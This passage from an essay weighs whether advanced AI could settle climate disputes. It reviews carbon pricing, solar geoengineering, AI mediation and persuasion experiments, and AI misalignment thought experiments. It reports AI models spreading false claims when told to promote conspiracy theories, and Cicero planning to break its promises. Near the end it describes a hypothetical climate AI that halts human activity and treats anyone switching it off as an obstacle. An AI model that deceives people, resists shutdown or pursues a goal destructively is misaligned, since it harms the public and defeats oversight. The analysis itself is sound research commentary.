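Evidence narrowed the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over discount rates. The EPA based its rates mainly on the market, as Nordhaus recommends, but they were closer to Stern's. It used the interest on US government bonds, which averaged about 1.5% to 2% a year after inflation from 1991 to 2020. Surveys of economists also gave a median of 2%. But the agency still had to choose safe bonds over riskier investments, which usually pay more.

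In 2025 the federal government stopped using these values. President Trump had ordered a review of the social cost of carbon, and in May the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a law plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). Under the guidance, agencies that have to count emissions should not put a dollar value on them. Unless the law demands otherwise, they should also ignore harm outside the United States, which made up about six-sevenths of the total harm in one comparison.

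Clark's stated reason is that the uncertainties are too great, and he lists eight, including how much people are causing climate change, how fast economies will grow and which discount rate to use. A superintelligence could reduce several of these, and the dollar values might then return if uncertainty were the only objection. But no forecast can determine whether an American regulator should care about a flood in Pakistan.

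Leaving out the price of carbon emissions is also a choice about values, because officials then count the harm as zero when they add up dollars. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the value of cutting carbon emissions "is certainly not zero". If an appeals court now requires agencies to price emissions, Clark wants them to ask the Justice Department about their options for not following the ruling.

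In February 2026 EPA went further and repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency argued mainly that the law gives it no authority to regulate vehicles for the sake of the global climate, and that ending all emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate through 2100. Any single country in the 100-country world could defend doing nothing with an argument much like the second.

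In September EPA also repealed its 2024 carbon limits for power plants. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) write in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* that the agency now proposes to find that it has no authority over these emissions. Their employer, the environmental group NRDC, is suing over the repeal. The courts will have to decide what the Clean Air Act allows, which they can't determine from a more accurate social cost of carbon.

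### Dimming the sun

Cheap substitutes helped end the dispute over CFCs. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, also looks cheap, but it could start a new dispute.

In the most studied form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw up roughly 15 million tonnes of the gas, and the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. To offset the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, the droplets would have to reflect 1 to 2% of incoming sunlight. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic. Rainfall would also change, and the ozone layer might recover more slowly.

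Wake Smith, a former aviation executive who studies the subject, estimated in 2020 that each degree of cooling would cost about $18 billion a year. Friedman's plan for cutting emissions costs more than 300 times as much. Smith's figure covers putting the material into the air but excludes any harm to people whose rain fails, which could cost more.

The droplets fall out of the air within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep flying. If the world came to rely on a degree of cooling and the flights stopped, most of that degree would return within a decade or two. At the faster end of that range, the world would warm at about four times the present rate, leaving crops, forests and governments little time to adjust. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that such a shock is less likely than it sounds, because several countries could afford spare aircraft and would have months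 to restart the flights. Their argument is a good reply to the fear of an accident or a terrorist attack, but it is weaker if the flights stopped because the countries had quarrelled over them.

Nobody has yet done this on a scale that could change the temperature, and there is little research. Harvard University cancelled a planned balloon experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £57 million to a programme on cooling techniques that includes a few small outdoor experiments.

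Companies are also pursuing solar geoengineering. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Mexico announced a ban in 2023, after the company launched balloons there without permission. Stardust, an Israeli-American company that is developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in October 2025 and said it could be ready for outdoor experiments in April 2026.

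Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. No binding international treaty covers it. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, Switzerland proposed a group of experts to study the technique, but withdrew the proposal when governments couldn't agree. Several African countries wanted an agreement not to use it, and feared that a study would make it look respectable.

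### Who sets the temperature

Cutting emissions requires countries to cooperate, so the world does too little of it. But solar geoengineering is cheap enough for one country to do alone, so the country that wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone. Weitzman called this a "free driver" problem in a 2015 paper.

Suppose three countries want 0, 1 and 2 degrees of cooling, and the harm to each is the square of the difference between the cooling it gets and the cooling it wants.

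- If the third country acts alone and cools the planet by 2 degrees, the harms are 4, 1 and 0, a total of 5.
- If all three settle on 1 degree, the harms are 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2.

The compromise is better overall, but it leaves the third country worse off, and that country can afford to go ahead anyway. Making the technique cheaper doesn't help, because the third country's power comes from the low price. The substitutes for CFCs caused no such problem, since no country wanted a thinner ozone layer.

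A superintelligence could forecast each country's rainfall under each cooling setting far better than present models. Its forecasts might calm a government with unfounded fears of drought, but they might also show another government for the first time that its country would lose its monsoon so that a neighbour could have cooler summers. Weitzman proposed that countries vote, with more cooling allowed only if a large enough majority wants it. He showed that, in his model, setting the required majority correctly gives the best result for the world as a whole. A machine could calculate that majority, but the vote would still work only if outvoted countries with their own aircraft accepted the result.

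The free-driver argument exaggerates how freely one country could act. The flights would have to continue for decades, and other countries would see them. A powerful neighbour could impose sanctions, shoot down the aircraft or release gases that warm the planet again. A small state probably couldn't continue if the United States or China objected. So in practice the temperature would depend on which governments can threaten the others, and better climate science wouldn't change that.

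### Whether knowledge brings people together

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that knowledge generally can't be relied on to settle disputes, because nature is complex enough to supply sound facts for every side. A geneticist may see a modified crop as a precise change to one plant, while an ecologist sees an organism that could spread, and neither is mistaken. More research then gives each side more to cite. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the United States planned to bury nuclear waste, years of study left scientists less certain about how fast water moves through the rock. Sarewitz concluded that people should first argue openly about values, then ask scientists to help them reach the goals they choose.

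His examples are disputes that lasted, so they can't show how often evidence ends one. Part of his argument also depends on specialists each knowing only one field. A superintelligence that had mastered every field might combine their findings into one account, which would leave the geneticist and the ecologist with less to disagree about.

Knowledge can also lead people to take a problem seriously before any dispute is settled. The political scientist Bentley Allan, quoted in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, observes that scientists helped put global warming on the political agenda by presenting it as a security threat with possibly catastrophic consequences, even though large uncertainties about it remained.

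In 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether ignorance explains why Americans disagree about climate change. They asked 1,540 adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their basic science and their skill with numbers. People with high scores disagreed with one another more than people with low scores did, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were the cause. Those with higher scores were less worried if they favoured hierarchy and self-reliance, and slightly more worried if they favoured equality and community.

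Kahan explains this as a cooperation problem. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but an unpopular opinion can lose that person friends. Each person therefore benefits from using their intelligence to defend what their group believes, even though everyone is worse off if society gets the answer wrong.

Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found a similar pattern in 2017 using the General Social Survey, which interviews a representative sample of Americans. Liberals and conservatives with more education and scientific knowledge disagreed more about climate change than those with less. People with more education and knowledge were also more divided, along political or religious lines, over stem cells, evolution and the Big Bang. But Drummond and Fischhoff found little sign of this pattern for genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Knowledge seems to go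 with division mainly on topics where people's views already signal their political or religious identity.

Both studies compare different people at one moment, so they can't show that learning more makes people disagree more. People who know more science may also follow politics more closely and know better what their side thinks. A wider gap also doesn't mean that both sides are mistaken. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 93% of Democrats with high scientific knowledge attributed climate change mostly to human activity, compared with 49% of Democrats with low knowledge. Republicans hardly differed by knowledge, so the gap was wider among better-informed people mainly because more of the Democrats agreed with the scientists.

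Kahan and colleagues also tested the explanation in an experiment published in 2017. They showed 1,111 Americans a table of numbers that was easy to misread. They told some people that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others that they showed whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. People who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret the skin cream table correctly. Their advantage on the gun table was much larger when the right answer suited their politics.

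This result has not held up well. In 2017 Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found that people favoured answers that suited them, but did not find that numerate people did so more. When people had to compare rival readings of the table, the numerate ones were better at picking the correct reading even when it went against their beliefs. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand also found no link between numerical ability and political bias in a large sample of Americans. So better-informed Americans are more divided about the climate, but it is now doubtful that cleverness makes people more biased.

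### Disputes that rest on mistakes

Some disagreements that look like conflicts of values would shrink if people knew more. Some supporters of the American bans on geoengineering believe that aircraft are already secretly spraying the public with chemicals. They are mistaken, and without that belief they would have one less reason to support a ban, though they might still object to anyone controlling the weather.

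The kind of knowledge matters too. Kahan had tested knowledge of general science, but in 2016 Jing Shi and colleagues surveyed about 2,500 people in six countries on their knowledge of climate change. People who knew more about its causes were more concerned, whatever their values. In the same year, Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported that a 400-word explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat made Americans more likely to accept that the planet is warming. They found no sign that it made conservatives less likely to accept it. These effects are modest, but they are evidence against the idea that facts only harden opinions.

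The French dispute over carbon taxes is probably the best example of a political fight that rests partly on mistakes. After the yellow vest protests, which began in 2018 over fuel taxes, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked about 3,000 people about a carbon tax whose revenue would be divided equally among all adults. About 70% of households would have gained money, but only 14% of people expected to. Most rejected the tax. Douenne and Fabre estimated that support would rise substantially if people believed that they would gain and that the tax would work. But most opponents of the tax didn't believe the estimate they were given for their own household.

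## Experiments in which AI mediates and argues political disputes

A machine could ask French opponents of the carbon tax why they doubted the estimate for their household, and answer each objection. It could also help a divided group write a statement that all its members accept. Researchers have tried both approaches on tens of thousands of people, using chatbots that are far from superintelligent.

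### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator built by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. They called it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they can debate under ideal conditions. The machine collects each person's views in private and then proposes wording that everyone might accept. Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

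1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The machine uses the predictions to hold a simulated election, in which every member has an equal vote and near-identical drafts can't split the vote.
4. The members see a set of drafts and rank them for themselves.
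5. Each member privately criticises the winning draft.
6. The machine writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The machine is designed only to produce wording that people will endorse. It doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group can end up with an inaccurate statement.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, Tessler and colleagues put people into 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to compete with the machine as mediator. These human mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for winning statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. That is a modest win over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. The criticism stage clearly helped,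 as people chose the revised statement over the first one about two-thirds of the time and also ranked it above a redraft that ignored their criticisms.

Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in a group as the gap between the percentages on the two sides of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The average gap grew by about eight points, equivalent to four people in every hundred switching to the larger side. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change.

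However, the mediator doesn't seem to need much intelligence. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, opinions converged in a similar way. The convergence may therefore come from the procedure of collecting private opinions and writing a shared draft, which people could have used without AI. The machine adds speed, writing in seconds what took the human mediators several minutes.

A mediator designed to win approval might side with the majority, so Tessler and colleagues measured where each statement fell between the two sides' opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

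The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks in 2023. Support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reaching net zero emissions from 75% to 80%. Opinions on Brexit, which Britons had already been disputing for seven years, didn't change, but one question is weak evidence that the machine has less effect on long-running disputes. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately before and after the sessions, so these results don't show whether the changes lasted.

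### What critics and developers have added

Critics have mostly attacked the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximise agreement may make it harder for people to speak for themselves. Volpe also argues that Habermas never wanted anyone to steer a discussion towards consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political questions.

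A steelworkers' union and a climate group might both endorse a statement calling for "a fair transition to clean steel" but still disagree about which plants should close and who should pay the people who lose their jobs. A vague statement can hide that disagreement until the closures begin.

Tessler and several others reply to this worry in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They suggest that common ground can include a clear account of what a group still disagrees about, which the group can then put to a vote or negotiate over. A machine that told the union and the climate group that they agreed on clean steel but not on closures would have helped them both. However, they also admit that researchers have done relatively little to test how well AI supports deliberation.

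*Habermolt* (2026) points out that although an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, each participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save a lot of time, but people who weren't there would not have heard the other side's arguments, and they might see no reason to accept a deal that their software made.

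### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Other researchers have had AI take a side. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the starting point for most later work. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that theory over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief fell about 16.5 points more than in the control group, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). The effect was still there two months later.

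Many psychologists had assumed that people hold such beliefs to express who they are or which group they belong to, so facts could do little to change them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which features of the conversation had lowered belief by changing them one at a time. In the normal version, average belief fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6.

- When the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.
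- When it had to inform people without trying to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points.
- When it kept its messages short, belief fell by 13.8 points.
- When people knew in advance that it would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points.

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker. Each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so Costello and colleagues may have missed smaller differences. In a second experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 in the control group. The AI also had a substantial effect on people whose friends and family mostly shared their theory, which is hard to explain if they believed it only to fit in.

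Most participants still believed their theory afterward. Of those who began the second experiment thinking their theory was more likely true than false, 23% ended the conversation thinking it more likely false.

Climate sceptics seem to respond in a similar way. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's specific doubts and their general scepticism about climate change. In the paper's new experiment, on 1,201 people who were already concerned about the climate, talking to a personalised chatbot corrected some of their mistakes about which actions help and made them more willing to take effective ones that were feasible for them. Greater willingness may not lead to action, however. The mistakes were also about facts, and someone who learns that the planet is warming may still think a carbon tax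 is unfair.

### Political opinions and votes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, reports the largest set of experiments on policy, where facts and values mix. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Opinions moved by an average of 9.4 points out of 100 compared with a control group. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

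In these experiments, giving the model personal information made it less than one point more persuasive, though many people fear that AI will persuade by studying each person's weaknesses. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values were less effective, and some did worse than the simple instruction.

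Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be 1.6 points more persuasive, and one trained with a hundred times as much would be 3.2 points more persuasive. On that trend, larger models would be somewhat more persuasive but far from irresistible. Training methods could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently, were 3.5 points apart. Nobody can be confident that either pattern would hold for a superintelligence, which might find methods of persuasion that no present model uses.

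The AI became less accurate as it became more persuasive. Across all the conversations, 81% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive.

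Americans were harder to move on their choice of president. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Americans had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates.

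### A contest with expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, persuade people. The debaters chose ten British policy issues and were paid to research them. Members of the public then had a text conversation with either a person or an AI model, without knowing which.

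Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points compared with a control group, and the debaters moved them by 8.3. The AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. No debater scored higher than the AI average, even after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

The AI lost its advantage and tied with the debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to roughly human speed and length. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12. So the AI seems to have won by saying more, with no sign that its individual arguments were better.

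AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. People who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children than a control group did. People who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more than the control group.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A shift of 1.9 points could still decide a close election if it reached everyone, but researchers had paid these people to spend about 14 minutes in a political argument, and few voters would do that unpaid. But many people now talk to chatbots every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

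### When the AI argues for something false

In most of these experiments, the AI argued for a reasonable position. But in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had it argue for and against conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false, with almost 4,000 Americans who were unsure what to believe. The instructions allowed the AI to lie in every version except the truthful one.

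| AI model | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against the theory | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | up 13.6 points | down 12.1 points | 27% |
| GPT-4o | up 11.9 points | down 12.9 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | up 4.6 points | down 11.0 points | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | up 23.2 points | down 17.1 points | 41% |
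| Grok 4 | up 20.9 points | down 18.5 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | up 16.1 points | down 25.3 points | 89% |

When the models were allowed to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. People even rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory. GPT-5.2 was the exception because it mostly did not follow its instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

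Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds and hardly affected its power to correct. The drop occurred partly because the model sometimes refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. But it could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which a line-by-line fact-check might not catch.

Two other results suggest that the truth has some advantage. When a second conversation corrected the false claims that GPT-4o without safeguards had made, belief fell to about six points below its starting level. People were also much more willing to share posts against a conspiracy theory after the AI had argued against it than posts in favour after the AI had argued for it. Perhaps they are more careful about what they say in public than about what they half believe in private.

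### Better reasons or a better persuader

A machine could end a dispute by giving people better reasons, or by being so persuasive that they agree even if its reasons are bad. Public opinion data would look the same in either case. The experiments show that people respond to what looks like evidence, which is encouraging, but are bad at telling whether it is true. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

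One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the same machine could have persuaded people of the opposite view. GPT-4o without safeguards could, so its success in convincing someone is almost no evidence that it was right. Very large changes of mind are a little more informative. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people when it argued against the theory, and in 7% when it argued for it. If it had argued each side equally often, about 70% of the people who moved that much would have heard the case against. The truthful version moved people 2.4 times as far when arguing against the theory as when arguing for it, so its success in convincing someone is better evidence that it was right, though still far from proof.

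A defender of AI persuasion could fairly say that 37 relevant claims make a better case than 12, provided the claims are accurate and somebody gets to answer them. But in these experiments nobody argued the other side during the conversation. Where people heard a correction afterwards, it undid the harm. People's agreement therefore deserves more trust if it survives the best available reply than if they have heard only one fluent advocate. This matters more as machines get smarter, because fewer people will be able to spot the flaw in an argument for themselves.

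A value question may have no true answer to compare the result with. If an AI moves someone from Nordhaus's discount rate to Stern's without telling them anything new about the economy or the climate, we can't call the change a correction. We could test whether the person would keep the new view after learning how the AI had argued and hearing an equally well-argued case for the old one, but none of these experiments did.

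### Disagreements with too little in common

Some disputes may not end even if everyone reasons well. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses disputes, such as those over abortion, immigration and war, in which people's positions are part of who they are. The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that some disagreements are this deep because the two sides don't share "framework propositions", the basic assumptions they would need to settle them.

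Suppose one person opposes abortion because she believes a soul is present from conception, and another supports abortion rights because he thinks only a being capable of experience can have interests. A scan of the fetus's brain could change his mind about abortion at 24 weeks, but it isn't evidence about souls. She might cite scripture, which he doesn't accept as evidence. More intelligence would help each of them work out what follows from their starting point, which might leave them further apart.

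Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think it is a mistake to aim for the middle in such cases. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of opinions about immigration after talking to a chatbot may have thought again, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine, and the score doesn't show which. They instead take their aim from the 19th-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that people should engage with opposing views even when those views are wrong. An opponent may be right, or partly right, and even a mistaken opponent makes people understand why they hold their own position.

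In their prototype, CONSIDER, the user picks a topic and narrows it to a specific question, such as whether a particular act in a particular war was justified. One AI program asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct. A second program uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, with values and commitments it won't give up. Fixing the profile in advance is meant to stop the opponent from drifting towards the user's view, as chatbots tend to do. A third program argues from the profile and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or values. Other programs then show the user where the sides agreed and disagreed, and how open the user was to being wrong.

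This last part could also help in the climate disputes. Someone who wants slower emissions cuts might discover that they accept the forecasts of damage and object only to paying to help future people who will be much richer. They could then stop arguing about temperature measurements, which would leave a smaller and more honest dispute.

Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER does this. Sixteen experts who tried it in February 2026 warned that people might start to prefer arguing with a machine to talking with their neighbours, adopt its wording as their own opinion, or treat the conversation as a contest and become more stubborn. The prototype can't look anything up, so it may fail to challenge a user who has the facts wrong.

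### Bargaining and checking that others keep their word

People who will never share values can still make a deal. In a cooperation problem, they may not need persuading, because everyone already wants the result and only doubts that the others will do their part. An AI might help them find terms they can agree on and then check that everyone keeps to them.

A mediator could ask each side in private for the worst deal it would accept, and reveal nothing unless the answers overlap. Suppose a poor country would close a coal plant for $600 million and a rich one would pay up to $800 million. Any price in between benefits both, but each country could get a better price by misstating its limit. If the poor one claims that it needs $750 million and the rich one claims that it can pay only $650 million, the mediator finds no overlap. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in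 1983 that if both sides can keep their limits secret and walk away, and it isn't certain in advance that a worthwhile deal exists, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without money from outside. This would hold even for a superintelligent mediator unless it could work out the countries' real limits for itself, and they might not want a mediator that could do that.

Tests of AI bargaining have mostly used games, simulations and small commercial deals. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents, but Peter Park and colleagues later pointed out that it had made promises it was planning to break. Also in 2022, DeepMind researchers found that simpler programs that could make agreements in Diplomacy did better than those that couldn't. Programs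 that broke their agreements did better still, until the others began to punish them.

In 2022, Tianyu Zhang and colleagues built a simulation in which AI-controlled regions trade, grow and negotiate emissions cuts. Researchers can use it to compare negotiation rules easily, but the software can force a region to honour a commitment, which nobody can do to China or the United States. In a trial by the retailer Walmart, a chatbot reached deals with about two-thirds of the suppliers involved, mostly over discounts and payment terms. None of these tests involved governments bargaining over something they cared about.

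Better checks on whether countries comply could do more for cooperation than better bargaining. In the 100-country world, each country gains 40 a year while everyone cuts emissions, and a country that secretly stops cutting gains another 9.5. It would be 95 ahead after ten years undetected, but only 9.5 ahead if a satellite exposed it after one year. It would lose that 9.5 in three months if all the others stopped cutting too, but each of them would lose 39.5 a year by stopping, so their threat to do so isn't very believable. A trade penalty like the one in the Montreal Protocol would hurt them less, but governments would have to agree to impose it.

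AI has already improved this kind of checking. The treaty that bans nuclear tests is monitored by a worldwide network of sensors, which has to pick out explosions from thousands of earthquakes. In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported that their program, NET-VISA, missed about 60% fewer seismic events than the software then in use. When the United States Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, one of the main objections was that cheating might go undetected. Detection is much better now, but the treaty is still not in force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it.

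For climate agreements, the closest test is the United Nations Environment Programme's alert system for methane, which uses satellites and machine learning to find large leaks and notifies the governments and companies responsible. In 2024 the programme reported that only about 1% of its alerts had received a substantive response. A year later the figure was 12%. Many of these leaks are cheap to fix, and some owners can recover the full cost of repairs by selling the gas they save.

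## A machine told to stop global warming that pursues the wrong goal

The methane alerts leave the repairs to people, and most of them don't respond. A government tired of waiting might put a far more capable machine in charge of power stations, factories and farms, and order it to end emissions. The best-known thought experiment about AI and the climate begins with that order. The machine calculates that the quickest way to end emissions is to halt human activity, perhaps by blocking the distribution of food, and it treats anyone who tries to switch it off as an obstacle. The story shows that an order to cut emissions doesn't mention anything else people care about, which is a problem with much weaker machines too. The Italian climate researcher Antonello Pasini says in Avvenire's *IA e clima, l’apocalisse può attendere* (2026) that the story sounds like science fiction, and as a forecast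 it does.

### Russell's examples

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has done the most to spread the idea. In the New York Times, Russell (2019) imagined a superintelligent climate control system told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. The system concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

He went further in a BBC radio interview, which Wells describes in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?* If people forbade the machine to kill anyone, it could instead convince them to have fewer children and reach the same result more slowly. This would take a far better persuader than any that researchers have tested, since the effects of a single conversation mostly faded within a year.

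Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* gives a subtler example. People ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It invents a catalyst that makes the sea and the air react very quickly, which returns the ocean's acidity to normal. But the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

Some of the details aren't quite right. Getting rid of everyone would end emissions, but much of the extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries, so the machine would still have to remove it. If a quarter of the oxygen disappeared, people at sea level would get about as much as people in Bogotá do now, though people in La Paz would be in serious trouble. Even with these corrections, the orders still leave out things people want, because nobody asking for less acidic oceans would think to add that they also want to keep the oxygen.

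### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

A proxy goal is a measurable target that stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically when pursuing such a goal does harm. In their model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The machine's goal counts only some of those features, and the machine keeps changing the world until it can score no higher on that goal.

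Suppose people have 90 units of resources to divide among clean air (a), food (f) and liberty (l), and their welfare is

ln a + ln f + ln l

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less the more people already have, and makes having almost none of something extremely bad. People begin with dirty air and plenty of food and liberty, and they reward the machine only for clean air.

| Stage | Clean air | Food | Liberty | Welfare |
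|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 40 | 40 | 9.7 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10.2 |
| Gains used up | 56 | 17 | 17 | 9.7 |
| Machine finishes, leaving 1 unit of each | 88 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

The machine improves people's welfare at first, because clean air was what they most lacked. Once clean air, food and liberty are equal, each further unit of clean air lowers welfare, but the machine's score keeps rising. If the machine doesn't have to leave at least one unit each of food and liberty, welfare falls without limit as the two approach zero. At a hundredth of a unit each, welfare is -4.7.

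Extra wealth doesn't solve this. If the machine also makes the world ten times richer, it will divide 900 units into 898, 1 and 1, and welfare will be 6.8, still well below the starting level. Optimists usually answer that there will be enough for everyone, but this assumes that the machine leaves some of the wealth for the things its goal omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for a wide range of cases. Whenever the machine reaches a final state, everything that its goal omits is at the lowest level possible. That may be tolerable if the lowest level is not very low. But they also prove that, for any level of welfare one cares to name, the machine will end up below it if two conditions hold:

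- Any large enough change to the world, in whatever direction, is either impossible or makes people worse off.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

Under these conditions it doesn't matter which features the goal includes, as long as it leaves one out.

The proof assumes that the goal never changes and that the machine pursues it as far as possible. A weaker machine that got stuck at 40 units of clean air would have left people better off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which a machine has a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. It shows that random or simple behaviour is safe under its conditions, and that the danger comes from competence. A robot controlled by an untrained program falls over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange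 the world until people could no longer live in it. Limiting the machine's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful.

Marklund and colleagues contrast goals about outcomes with goals about actions, such as imitating what a person would do. Imitation is much safer, but a machine that only copies people can't invent things people don't know how to make, such as a cure for cancer or cheap zero-emission cement. To get such inventions, people have to reward a result without specifying how to reach it, which leaves the machine free to reach it in a way they would hate.

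### Stating the constraints as well

The climatologist Riccardo Valentini, a member of the United Nations' climate panel, told Avvenire that a company using AI to cut its emissions obviously has to add that production, income and the budget should stay the same. He said the AI will then suggest technologies that don't hurt the business, and that this is more or less how people use AI today.

In the example, guaranteeing minimum amounts works very well if the list is complete. If people guarantee at least 20 units each of food and liberty, the worst the machine can do is 50, 20 and 20. Welfare is then 9.9, higher than at the start. But if they guarantee 30 units of food and forget liberty, the machine chooses 59, 30 and 1, and welfare drops to 7.5.

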